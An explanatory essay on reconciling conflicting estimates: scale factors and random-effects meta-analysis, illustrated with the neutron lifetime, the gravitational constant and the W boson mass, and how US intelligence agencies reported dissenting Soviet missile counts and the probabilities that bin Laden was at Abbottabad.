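This average uses data up to the end of 2022, so it does not include NIST's 2026 result, 6.67387 ± 0.00038. That result agrees with CODATA's recommended value, which is 0.00043 higher, a difference of about one combined standard error. It does not agree with the French measurement. Adding it as a seventeenth result would lower the average by only about 0.000004. A model asked for the gravitational constant should still give 6.67430 ± 0.00015, and mention the NIST figure if the reader wants the latest measurement.

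The new result can also be used to test whether the enlarged errors were realistic. Kumar fitted the older measurements, leaving out the French 2014 result because NIST used the same balance, and compared NIST's four separate results with the fit. The four results were extremely improbable given the stated errors, but with all the errors enlarged by a factor of about 3, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large 38 percent of the time.

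However, this calculation enlarges NIST's errors for the four results as well as the errors for the older results. If only the older average gets a larger error, the probability falls to about 2 in 10 million. The reassuring result depends on assuming that NIST's stated errors were too small by the same factor as everyone else's. The four results give that assumption some support, because they scatter almost three times as much as expected from their stated errors.

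### How often stated errors are too small

Such disagreement is common in particle physics. Hanson (2007), in *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics*, compared 99 measurements of the lifetimes of five particles with the Particle Data Group's values. The measurements scattered about twice as widely as their stated errors predicted. He also looked at 64 of the group's tables with three or more results. Half needed a scale factor, averaging 2.0, even though the editors had already removed results they distrusted.

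S assumes that every team understated its error by the same factor, in which case the results would follow a wider bell curve. Hanson found that the middle half of the results was only 1.36 times as wide as expected, but 6.6 percent of the results were far out in the tails, where a bell curve of any width would put 0.7 percent. Most teams seem to have understated their errors slightly, while a few missed something large. Part of this pattern could come from combining five particles that each need a different factor, but Bailey's much larger collection has a similar surplus of extreme disagreements.

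Hanson concluded that Student's t, a distribution with long tails, describes the data far better than a bell curve, with odds of about 55,000 to 1. In an average based on such a distribution, a result far from the rest has less influence, so nobody has to decide whether to exclude it. But the odds fell to 42 to 1 when he removed a single measurement, the neutron lifetime from the 2005 gravitational trap. That measurement was 9.5 standard errors from the official average of the time, but it is only 0.2 standard errors from today's because the average later moved. His comparison therefore counts some mistakes in the averages as mistakes by the experimenters.

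### Giving each experiment its own bias

Erler and Ferro-Hernández (2020) raise several objections to the rule in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*. The rule doesn't enlarge the error on a quantity measured only once, although no second measurement has confirmed it. S can also change when a team splits its data into several results or merges several into one, although the evidence stays the same. And S depends only on χ²/(N − 1), although the same ratio is much stronger evidence of a problem when there are fifty results than when there are three.

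They propose treating each experiment as if it had its own unknown bias. These biases follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread τ (here not the neutron's lifetime). A result with stated error σ then gets the weight

w = 1 / (σ² + τ²)

If the results agree, τ is probably near zero and the answer is close to the ordinary weighted mean. If they scatter, τ is probably larger, which increases the error and makes the weights more equal. For example, results with errors of 0.3 and 2.0 normally have weights in a ratio of 44 to 1. With τ = 2, the ratio is about 2 to 1. The data can't determine τ exactly, so the method averages over its plausible values, starting from an assumption about how likely hidden biases are. Meta-analysts in medicine use similar methods.

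Unlike the scale factor, this method can change the average. For the neutron lifetime data available in 2020, combining beam and bottle experiments, the scale-factor method gave 879.7 ± 0.8 seconds and this method gave 880.5 seconds, with errors of +1.0 and −0.8. For the bottle experiments alone, the averages were 879.35 and 879.53 seconds, respectively, with nearly the same error.

Erler and Ferro-Hernández think it reasonable to let a large group of less precise results outweigh one very precise result that disagrees, since many teams are unlikely to err in the same direction. This argument is good when the teams use different methods, but it is weaker for the material-bottle experiments, because a shared mistake in correcting for neutrons lost at the walls could shift all their results in the same direction.

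They acknowledge that the method penalises precise experiments most. In the neutron data, this gave the less precise beam measurement more influence and pulled the average up. The average has since moved down, so in this case the method did slightly worse than the scale factor.

Hidden errors may differ in size between experiments, although using a single τ implies that they don't. When Kumar compared ways of enlarging the errors on measurements of the gravitational constant, multiplying them all by a common factor fitted the results somewhat better than adding a fixed amount to each. The comparison used sixteen results, which are too few to settle the question, and the better method may differ from one quantity to another.

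### Why the choice of data matters more

The Particle Data Group defends its procedure by arguing that the choice of data matters more than the formula. Its editors rely on physicist Barry Taylor's comparison of averaging methods, which found that no formula copes well with both of the main problems in the data, a mistaken outlier and a mistaken main body of results. The editors often consult outside experts about which results to include. If nobody can tell which results are right, they use S to warn readers that the experiments don't yet allow a precise answer, and readers can redo the average with a different selection of results.

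They add that their problem is milder than CODATA's, because statistical errors are at least as large as systematic errors in much of their data and are easier to estimate. Most of their averages have changed little over the years except to become more precise.

Redoing the neutron average supports their main point. Leaving out the 2018 gravitational trap gives 878.1 ± 0.3 seconds. Using only the magnetic traps gives 877.8 ± 0.3, and using only the bottles with material walls gives 880.0 ± 0.7. Switching between the two kinds of bottle changes the average by more than 2 seconds, while switching to Erler and Ferro-Hernández's method changed the bottle average by only 0.2. A model that averages figures should therefore list the ones it included, which is more informative than naming the formula.

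The 2010 average for the neutron lifetime shows how badly a choice of data can turn out. The editors left out the 2005 gravitational trap's bottle result of 878.5 seconds and averaged seven older results to get 885.7 ± 0.8 seconds. Patrignani records that the average later fell to 880.2 seconds, which the editors noted was a drop of 6.9 of the old standard deviations.

Including the 2005 result at once would have given a better answer. If the seven older results scattered about as much as their errors predicted, the average of all eight would have been roughly 881.9 ± 1.5 seconds. Today's value is below that average by 2.5 times its error, and below the average the editors published by nine times its error. Merging the seven into one figure before adding the new result would also have given 881.9, but with an error of 3.6, just large enough for the range to include today's value.

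## How meta-analysts pool studies that differ

The scale factor is based on the assumption that results disagree because somebody misjudged an error. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of separate studies, mostly in medicine, usually assume that the true effect can vary between studies. A drug may work better in one trial than in another because the patients were younger or the dose was higher. Both trials can then be right, and readers need to know how much their results differ.

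### One true value or many

In the common-effect model (older texts call it "fixed-effect"), every study estimates a single true value μ. A study's result x differs from it only by a chance error ε, whose typical size is the study's standard error σ:

x = μ + ε

The random-effects model adds a term u for the distance between a study's own true value and the average of all the true values, which is now what μ stands for:

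x = μ + u + ε

The model assumes that the u values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the two models are the same. The larger τ is, the more the studies differ for reasons other than chance. Meta-analysts call this variation heterogeneity.

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, discusses the choice between the models in its handbook's statistics chapter, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026). The chapter notes that a treatment is unlikely to have exactly the same effect in every study unless it has no effect at all. Many statisticians therefore prefer random effects. Others defend the common-effect average because it summarises the studies at hand and needs fewer assumptions. The chapter doesn't recommend one model for every case, but it says reviewers should never choose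 by testing for heterogeneity first, because such a test often misses real differences when there are only a few small studies.

### The neutron results with a spread added

The simplest way to fit a random-effects model is the DerSimonian-Laird method. It starts from the ordinary weighted average, with weights w = 1/σ², and the statistic

Q = Σw(x − x̄)²

This is the physicists' χ² under another name. For the eight bottle measurements of the neutron lifetime, the average is 878.35 seconds and Q is 23.8, when chance alone would give about 7. The method then turns the excess into an estimate of τ², where k is the number of studies:

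τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]

τ² = (23.8 − 7) / (17.28 − 7.83) ≈ 1.78

Meta-analysts treat a negative result as zero. Here τ is about 1.3 seconds, so the experiments scatter by that much beyond their stated errors. The most precise of them, the 2025 Los Alamos result, has a stated error of only 0.3 seconds.

Each result now gets the weight w* = 1/(σ² + τ²). For the Los Alamos result, σ² is 0.09, and adding the τ² of 1.78 cuts its weight from 11.3 to 0.54. Its share of the total weight falls from 65 to 20 percent, while the share of the least precise result rises from 1 to 6 percent. Because the Los Alamos figure is among the lowest, the average rises by almost a second, to 879.3 ± 0.6 seconds. The official figure is 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds.

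The drop in weight follows from the model. An experiment with a tiny σ measures its own value of μ + u very precisely, but it can't determine how large u is. Even a perfect measurement would be only one draw from a distribution with a spread of 1.3 seconds.

Many meta-analyses also report I², the share of the observed variation that comes from heterogeneity:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q = 16.8 / 23.8 ≈ 71%

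Under Cochrane's rough guide, an I² of 71 percent "may represent substantial heterogeneity", though the guide's bands overlap and Cochrane warns against treating them as thresholds. I² is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how far apart the results are in seconds. If all eight lifetimes stayed the same but their stated errors doubled, Q would be 5.9 and I² would be zero.

### The range for a new study

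The prediction interval puts the spread back into the original units. It is the range in which the true value in a new, similar study should lie:

μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ̂ is the pooled mean, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which accounts for the limited number of studies, k. With eight studies, t is 2.36 and the 95 percent prediction interval for the neutron lifetime is 875.8 to 882.8 seconds. An older version of the formula, still common in published work, uses k − 2 degrees of freedom and gives 875.7 to 882.9 seconds.

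The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is much narrower, at 878.1 to 880.5 seconds. More experiments would shrink it further, because they would locate the centre of the distribution more precisely. They wouldn't shrink the prediction interval much, since the spread between experiments would remain.

In medicine, the two intervals can support different conclusions. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, reanalysed a Cochrane review of 16 studies in which the same midwife or small team looked after a woman from pregnancy to early parenthood. On average, this care multiplied the risk of a caesarean by 0.91, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.99. That interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, but the prediction interval of 0.74 to 1.12 includes it. In a new setting like those studied, this care might reduce the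 risk by as much as 26 percent or increase it by as much as 12 percent. On the same assumptions, the risk would rise in roughly one setting out of six.

"Midwife care reduces caesareans by 9 percent" is therefore a fair summary of the average effect but a poor forecast for a particular hospital. If the person asking runs a maternity ward, a language model that finds the review should also give the prediction interval.

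Siemens and colleagues found a similar pattern in 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure. The programmes improved scores on a 105-point quality-of-life questionnaire by 7.4 points on average, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3. The prediction interval runs from an improvement of 20 points to a worsening of 5. Siemens and colleagues suggest translating such ranges into proportions, which most readers will find easier to use. They take 5 points as the smallest change that matters to patients, and estimate that about 65 percent of comparable studies would show an improvement of at least that size and 2.6 percent would show a worsening of at least that size.

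### What the spread means for a constant of nature

A neutron's mean lifetime is the same in every laboratory, so here u has to be each experiment's unknown bias, as in the method of Erler and Ferro-Hernández, rather than a real difference in the quantity. The random-effects formulas apply unchanged.

For the neutron lifetime, the prediction interval, 875.8 to 882.8 seconds, is the range in which another bottle experiment's result would be expected to fall if its own chance error were negligible. The lifetime itself is a single number, so the relevant range for its uncertainty is the confidence interval, 878.1 to 880.5 seconds, rather than the prediction interval.

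Even the confidence interval is only right if the biases average out to zero. Deeks and colleagues make the same point about flawed trials, and think the biases are unlikely to average out. If all the bottles lose neutrons in some way nobody has noticed, all eight measured lifetimes are too short, and τ can't be used to detect the error.

The main beam result, 887.7 ± 2.25 seconds, gives some idea of how much the spread can explain. Allowing for a typical bottle-sized bias as well as the stated errors, its distance from the random-effects mean is

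(887.7 − 879.3) / √(2.25² + 1.33² + 0.62²) ≈ 3.1

The beam result is about 4.1 combined errors from the official average. The conflict therefore looks less severe, but the beam result would still be unusual if it came from the same distribution as the bottle results.

For the gravitational constant, the choice of model changes the estimate by more than the official uncertainty. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, applied both approaches to 16 measurements. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², CODATA's common factor gave 6.67429 ± 0.00015, and the DerSimonian-Laird method gave 6.67399 ± 0.00025, with τ = 0.00056.

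"Shades of dark uncertainty and consensus value for the Newtonian constant of gravitation" criticises both methods of enlarging the reported errors. Multiplying the errors leaves four of the less precise measurements with almost no influence. Adding the same extra uncertainty, τ, to every result penalises those near the consensus as much as those far from it, although the outliers are more likely to have a large hidden bias. The paper instead sorts the measurements into overlapping clusters, each with its own τ, and estimates G as (6.67408 ± 0.00024) × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

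Random effects seem a safer default than multiplying all the stated errors by a common factor when nobody knows how those errors are wrong. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) describes a simulation that used each model on data generated by the other. When the true errors were a common multiple of the stated ones, the random-effects intervals still contained the true mean about 95 percent of the time. When the errors had an added spread, the common-factor intervals contained it less than half the time. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) likewise describes a common factor as poorly suited to averages across laboratories, whose systematic errors can be very different.

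Safer intervals don't guarantee a better point estimate. If the Los Alamos team really has measured the neutron's lifetime to within 0.3 seconds, cutting its weight to 20 percent discounts the best evidence available.

### When Cochrane advises against pooling

Deeks and colleagues say that a reviewer who finds heterogeneity should first check the data again. For example, entering a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation makes a study look too precise, so studies that agree can seem to contradict each other.

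Meta-analysts next ask whether an average would be meaningful. Cochrane's rules allow pooling only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough for the answer to be clinically meaningful. How similar they must be depends on the question. Trials of five different drugs from one class can reasonably be averaged if the reader wants to know about the class, but not if she has to choose one of the five. The handbook also warns that quoting any average may mislead when results vary a lot, especially if some studies show benefit and others harm. A systematic review may describe its studies without pooling them.

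Explaining heterogeneity is better than averaging over it. For the neutron lifetime, the obvious candidate is the split between magnetic traps and bottles with material walls, which accounts for about two-thirds of Q. The bell curve assumed in the random-effects model therefore describes the spread poorly. The pooled mean of 879.3 seconds lies between the two groups' averages, 877.8 and 880.0 seconds, in a region that neither group's results favour.

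Cochrane would treat this explanation with caution, because people noticed the split after seeing the results. If people try enough ways of dividing the studies, one will usually separate the high results from the low. Deeks and colleagues trust only subgroups that reviewers chose in advance, and they advise against regressing results on study characteristics when there are fewer than ten studies. The neutron split is better supported than most, since neutrons can be lost at material walls and magnetic traps were built to avoid that.

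Meta-analysts consider it generally unwise to drop a study because its result is out of line. Almost every study differs from the others in some way, so an excuse for dropping it is easy to find. They prefer to run the analysis with and without the outlier and report both results.

### Estimating a spread from a handful of studies

Eight studies are too few to estimate precisely how widely a whole population of studies would scatter. The Q-profile method, a standard way to put limits on τ, gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 3.4 seconds for the neutron data. The prediction interval depends directly on τ, so its limits are much less certain than they appear.

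DerSimonian-Laird was the only estimator of τ² in Cochrane's software until 2024. The default is now restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the spread that makes the observed scatter most probable, after allowing for the mean being estimated from the same data. Simulation studies disagree on the best estimator. Deeks and colleagues cite several that favour Paule-Mandel, and a more recent study that recommends REML but finds no method best in every case. They add that the choice seldom changes the pooled mean much. For the neutron, REML gives a τ of about 1.4 seconds and the same mean and error to one decimal place.

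A more serious problem is that the usual confidence interval treats τ as if it were known exactly. The Hartung-Knapp correction replaces the squared error of the mean with one calculated from the scatter of the results themselves,

SE² = Σw*(x − μ̂)² / [(k − 1)Σw*]

and multiplies by t instead of the usual 1.96. For the neutron the new error is almost the same as the old one, but the larger multiplier widens the confidence interval from 878.1–880.5 to 877.8–880.7 seconds.

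The Hartung-Knapp correction is useless with only two studies. If the beam average for the neutron lifetime, 888.1 ± 2.0 seconds, and the magnetic-bottle average, 877.8 ± 0.3, are treated as the only two results, the random-effects mean is 882.8 seconds. The ordinary 95 percent interval is 873 to 893 seconds, which is probably too narrow because τ is estimated from a single difference. The Hartung-Knapp multiplier for two studies is 12.7, which gives an interval of 817 to 948 seconds, far wider than any physicist's actual uncertainty.

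Deeks and colleagues give an example of three medical trials that all favour a treatment. But the corrected interval includes serious harm, and a doctor who relied on it might reject a treatment that works. Their software therefore suggests the correction only when there are more than two studies and the estimated τ² is above zero. If the estimate is zero, the correction can make the interval too narrow. When there are only two or three studies, they advise comparing the corrected and uncorrected intervals.

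Meta-analysts are encouraged to report prediction intervals when there are about five studies or more and no sign that small studies give systematically different results. Intervals based on so few studies can still be unreliable. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. With few studies, many of the 95 percent intervals covered nearly all the true effects, while some covered far fewer than 95 percent. The average could still be close to 95 percent, so the label describes the method's average coverage over many meta-analyses and may be badly wrong for any single one.

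### Studies that nobody published

All these methods assume that the available studies are a fair sample of those that researchers carried out. Often they aren't, because striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. This is called publication bias, and no pooling rule can remove it.

Suppose many small trials test a treatment that does nothing, each with a standard error of 1 point. Journals publish only the trials that find a statistically significant benefit, meaning a result above 1.96 points. The published trials will average about 2.3 points, and they will agree unusually well because nearly all of them lie just above the cut-off. Q will be low and τ will be zero, so a meta-analyst with ten of these trials would report a benefit of 2.3 ± 0.3 points with no heterogeneity.

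If a large trial that finds no effect, with a standard error of 0.2, is added to the small ones, the common-effect average falls to about 0.7 points because the large trial has most of the weight. The random-effects average is about 2.0, because the conflict between the large trial and the small ones produces a big τ, which makes the weights more equal. Both averages are well above the true value of zero, and the random-effects average, which meta-analysts usually prefer, is further from it.

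A reviewer can look for this pattern by plotting each result against its precision. If the small studies fall mostly to one side, some may be missing, although small studies can also differ for other reasons, such as weaker methods. In that case, Deeks and colleagues suggest showing both averages, or neither, or testing what happens without the small studies. Cochrane's handbook now also includes ROB-ME, a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence. A reviewer can use it to find out whether to distrust an average, but still won't have the unpublished results. A language model that pools the studies it finds also lacks those results, and may add to the bias if its search favours studies that attracted attention.

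### The mass of the W boson

Both traditions featured in a dispute over the mass of the W boson, a particle responsible for the force that makes neutrons decay. In 2022 CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider in the United States, measured the mass as 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Standard theory predicted 80,357 ± 6, and the world average of earlier measurements was 80,377 ± 12. The CDF result exceeded the theoretical prediction by about seven times their combined uncertainty, which would be a major discovery if correct.

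A computer scientist and a theoretical physicist in Ireland, Costello and Watts (2023), in *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results*, argued that the gap looked so large only because physicists had used a common-effect model. Experiments differ in countless small ways, in equipment, calibration and analysis. Each difference is too small for a cross-check to find, but together they shift every experiment's result by some random amount. Such shifts add to the stated errors, so Costello and Watts consider it inconsistent to correct for them by multiplying. In their view, a large Q is a reason to abandon the common-effect model, not to rescale the errors until the model fits. (They describe the scale factor without its square root, a slip that doesn't affect this argument.)

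From 14 of the more precise earlier measurements, they estimated a spread between experiments of 23 MeV. Including it in the comparison with theory gives

(80,433 − 80,357) / √(9² + 6² + 23²) ≈ 3.0

instead of 7. Two other versions of their analysis gave 2.6 and 2.4. Their world average was 80,381 ± 12 MeV, almost identical to the official one. The two methods agreed about the mass and disagreed about how surprising the next measurement should be.

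Their case depends on that 23 MeV, which is hard to estimate from experiments whose statistical errors averaged roughly 50 MeV. The newer data don't show such a spread. Without CDF, the five results in the current official average have a χ² of 0.5, when chance would give about 4, so the DerSimonian-Laird method would set τ to zero. Costello and Watts take an estimate of zero to mean that the studies are too few or too imprecise to measure a spread, not that there is none. That is a reasonable position with only five results, but it also means that these data can't justify 23 MeV.

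Physicists handled CDF's measurement of the W boson mass differently. *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements* (2023) reports that a working group from the collider experiments adjusted the measurements to use the same theoretical assumptions, then left out each experiment in turn. Without CDF, the rest had a 91 percent probability of being consistent and gave a mass of 80,369.2 ± 13.3 MeV. The alternative was to keep CDF and enlarge every error by a factor of about two, according to the Particle Data Group's *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (2023).

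Two more measurements have since strengthened the case against CDF. The 2026 edition of that review, by Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, gives the probability of consistency as 0.06 percent with CDF and 96.9 percent without it. Its world average, which excludes CDF, is 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV. Costello and Watts thank Grünewald for discussing an early version of their paper, but the review doesn't cite the paper or add a spread between experiments.

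The review also identifies no fault in the CDF analysis. It excludes the result for disagreeing with the others, a practice Cochrane calls unwise. The exclusion is easier to justify than most, since five results from three colliders agree closely and only CDF's doesn't. The review's chart also shows the excluded value directly below the average, so readers can see what is missing. A model that quotes the average of 80,362.5 ± 7.7 should also say that it excludes CDF's 80,433.5 ± 9.4.

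## How intelligence analysts report estimates that differ

Intelligence analysts can seldom weight results by their stated errors, as physicists and meta-analysts do, because their evidence is a mix of photographs, intercepted signals and informants' reports. Two agencies can study the same material and produce numbers that differ more than tenfold. US agencies have rules for putting such judgements into words, and they have long printed dissenting figures beside the main one. Both practices are useful to a language model, since many of the figures it finds also have no stated error.

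### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. They must describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, whether the source had real access to it, what might bias the source, and whether an adversary could be planting falsehoods. They must separate what they know from what they assume, and explain how their judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong. They should also assess plausible alternative explanations and list the signs that would make one of them more or less likely.

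Analysts express likelihood with words from a fixed scale. Each band of the scale has two equivalent terms, listed in separate columns, and ODNI discourages mixing terms from the two columns.

| Probability | Term | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
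| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The scale gives each word an agreed meaning, but the bands are wide. Estimates of 56 and 79 percent are both "likely", yet estimates of 44 and 46 percent get different labels, "unlikely" and "roughly even chance". Readers who see the word without the table have to guess the range. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studies intelligence estimates, said in a talk covered by Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* that such terms still mean very different things to different people. He called the guidelines a "very ineffective" way to stop miscommunication. When a language model has the percentage behind a word, it should report the percentage.

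The scale also applies only to claims that are true or false. An analyst can write that a missile count is likely to exceed 100, but can't apply "likely" to the count itself.

Analysts report their confidence in a judgement separately from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how well the analysts understand the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. When two teams they have never heard of play each other, they might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with almost no confidence. To keep likelihood and confidence distinct, the directive forbids stating both in the same sentence, so an analyst cannot write "We have high confidence that an attack is likely." The analyst could instead write: "An attack is likely. We have moderate confidence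 in this judgement, because two sources reported preparations but neither had seen any orders."

Under the directive, significant differences between agencies "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the analysis. The directive doesn't specify whether each agency's figure must appear, how prominently, or with what reasons. Declassified Cold War estimates reported disagreements much more fully than the directive requires.

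### Four counts of Soviet missiles

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by US intelligence agencies for the president and senior officials. In 1961 the most urgent question was how many intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers the Soviet Union had. These missiles could reach American cities in about half an hour. In March, a Joint Staff memorandum (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *NIE 11-8-61*, 1961) reported that the defence secretary wanted the narrowest range of estimates that the data would reasonably allow.

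The CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, contains four different answers for the number of Soviet launchers rather than a narrow range. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a CIA history that gives the number analysts later established.

| Operational ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
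| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| Later count | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The estimate's conclusions give the main figure in the third paragraph and the dissenting figures in footnotes. Each footnote names the dissenting official's post, gives his numbers, and cites the paragraphs where he explains his reasons. Those explanations take up several pages of the estimate.

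The dissenters also wrote footnotes about the evidence and the consequences. The main text cites "reasonably good evidence" for at least two to four launch complexes away from the test range. The Army and Navy called that evidence tenuous, while the Air Force saw reasonably good evidence for 10 to 15. According to the main text, the Soviet Union could already attack major US cities in a single salvo, but the Army's intelligence chief put the limit at four or five cities. Readers could therefore trace how different views of the evidence led to different counts and different judgments of the danger to the country.

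The agencies disagreed mostly about why nobody searching for launch sites had positively identified one outside the test range. The main text gives two possible explanations, poor coverage combined with Soviet secrecy or a small number of sites to find, and says the agencies couldn't tell which was right. The Air Force favoured the first explanation, while the Army and Navy favoured the second. The missile weighed up to 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and depended on railways, so the Army and Navy expected any large building programme to have been noticed.

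An invented calculation shows how much depended on coverage. Suppose there were ten launch complexes in places chosen independently, and analysts recognised every one they photographed. If they had covered a fifth of the suitable territory, the chance of missing all ten would be

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

and the Air Force's explanation would be tenable. With half the territory covered, the chance would fall to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

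Satellites soon provided that coverage. U-2 spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down. That August, according to Bird and Bird, the first successful photographic satellite brought back more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that the missile programme was largely a bluff.

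In a memorandum to the White House dated 6 September 1961 and since published by the State Department, intelligence officials wrote that estimates of Soviet long-range missile launchers ran from "a few" to 125 and that 50 to 100 was probably too high. Two weeks later, the agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), cut the figure to 10–25 launchers and explained both ends of the range. The agencies reached the low end by assuming a few launchers at the test range and one other complex, and the high end by allowing for some complexes they hadn't detected. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain launchers. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50.

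Even 10 was above the later count of four, though part of the gap is probably due to different definitions. The September figure included the test range, which the later count seems to leave out, since a 1963 estimate published by the State Department puts deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers at one complex. The September forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, contained the eventual 91, but none of the June forecasts did.

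### What an average would have hidden

Taking the middle of each range in June 1961, 5 for "a few" and 120 for the Air Force, the four positions average

(75 + 100 + 5 + 120) / 4 = 75

The average is exactly the middle of the main text's range, so it would have seemed to confirm that range. But it was about 19 times the later count, and reporting only the average would have hidden the one estimate that turned out to be right.

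An official who saw the differing estimates could tell that the answer depended on how much of the country the cameras had covered, and that more photographs would help more than further argument. An average of 75 would not have shown what to look for. In a similar dispute over Soviet bombers a few years earlier, the CIA's economists had found an assumption they could check. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, describes how the Air Force assumed that a Moscow factory built the planes in batches of ten. The economists noticed that tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the planes in batches of five, which roughly halved the production estimate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and the two sides reached a stalemate. The agencies dropped the high bomber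 forecasts only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and they decided that the Soviets were building missiles instead.

Naming the agency behind each figure also helped. Bird and Bird point out that the most exaggerated estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. It wanted more missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. These interests were a reason not to expect the errors to cancel out, though they didn't show who was right. Because each agency had signed its forecast, officials could check its record later. The Army and Navy came closest in all three years in the table, and the Air Force was furthest off.

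The State Department's intelligence chief dissented for a different reason, objecting that the main text gave only the probable number of launchers when officials also needed the largest number the evidence allowed. He put that maximum at 200 but stressed that a force half that size was much more likely. Without a maximum, he argued, readers couldn't tell whether numbers well above 100 were unlikely or impossible.

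Estimates of what a country could build are easy to confuse with estimates of what it intends to build. In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. According to the history in Bird and Bird, he explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. A model that compares an older forecast with a newer one should check whether both estimate the same quantity before reporting that the threat has shrunk.

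Printing every agency's figure doesn't guarantee that one of them is right. The 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and listed which agencies backed each. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the figures for mid-1961 as 50, 150 and 200. All were far too high, despite the 36 dissenting footnotes that Bird and Bird mention. In one footnote, the Army complained that its colleagues had dismissed the failed searches as insufficient evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right about this, but its own estimate was also too high.

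The estimate had been less accurate when the agencies agreed. In November 1957, when the Air Force and the CIA held the same view, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. It had 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 a year later. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had previously forecast 500 long-range bombers and, when that forecast collapsed, essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. Analysts may agree simply because they have all made the same assumption.

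If someone asks a language model how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1961, the model should give the later count of four, which apparently excludes those at the test range. That count has replaced the old estimates, so the model should include them only if the question is about what the US government believed. It should then give their range, from "a few" to at least 120, and explain why they differed.

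### The chances that bin Laden was there

In spring 2011, US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, summarise published accounts of a meeting that March with President Obama. The head of the CIA team on the case put the chance as high as 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, put it at 60 percent. Most people put it at about 80 percent, but some went as low as 40 or 30 percent. On the 2015 scale, these estimates range from "unlikely" to "very likely". Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

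They argue that a range of probabilities should never have been a puzzle. Imagine two urns of red and black marbles. In one, 40 percent of the marbles are red, and in the other 80 percent are. Someone who draws a red marble wins a prize, but can't tell which urn is which. The chance of winning is

½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60

An official who hears "40 percent" and "80 percent" and finds them equally plausible should act as though the chance were 60 percent. A range therefore always implies a single number when the official has to choose between courses of action. If the analysts don't supply it, the official has to work it out, and may do so badly. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that 50/50 implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. He would have offered the president a weighted average, with a separate statement of confidence.

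The average depends on how many people gave each estimate. The plain average of 95, 80, 60, 40 and 30 percent is 61 percent, but that counts the majority view only once. If six people in a group of ten had said 80 percent and one person had given each of the other figures, the average would have been about 70 percent.

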